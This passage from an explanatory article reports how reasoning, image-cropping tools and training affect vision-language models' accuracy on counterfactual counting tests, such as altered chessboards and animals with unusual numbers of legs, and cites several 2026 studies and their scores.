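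The older results with reasoning are mixed. On altered chessboards, the three reasoning models that Vo and colleagues tested scored between 27% and 44%, and the other two models scored 9%. GPT-5, which they added later, scored 85% on the chessboards but only 5% on questions about animals' legs. Across a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues describe the fall as overthinking, but models may reason for longer about harder questions. On 36% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning.

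Image tools let a model crop or enlarge part of a picture before answering. With them, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used them on just 30% of the questions. It was right on 52% of those questions, but it chose when to use the tools, so this doesn't show how accurate it would be if it always used them. For animals, it used tools on 40% of the questions and was right on only 8% of those.

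Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, removed that choice by giving models the crops and enlargements. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but on average it did little for several downloadable models or made them worse. Their test was harder in one respect, because the prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question. Results were similarly split on ordinary counting. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), tools for marking objects raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 25.2% to as much as 45.5%, but Qwen3-VL-32B's from 32.2% to at most 35.7%.

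Training can make a model more likely to use the image. *Evidence-RL* (2026) rewards a model during training when its answer depends on the part of the picture that supports it, and reports clear gains on tests where the usual answer is wrong. Other developers have trained models to point at each object. One of these, the very small Moondream-2B, correctly counted the legs of 74% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals, compared with 2% for the five leading models. Its counting mode returns a list of locations, and the researchers took the length of the list as the answer, so the model could not state the usual number. But pointing wasn't a general solution, because the same model scored 2% on the game boards and 0% on the patterned grids.

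Nobody appears to have published a paired test of this kind on the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, with reasoning and image tools switched on. They may do much better than the models in *CounterCount*. Their scores on ordinary pictures can't show whether they do, since Sonnet 5 already scored 96.9% on those.
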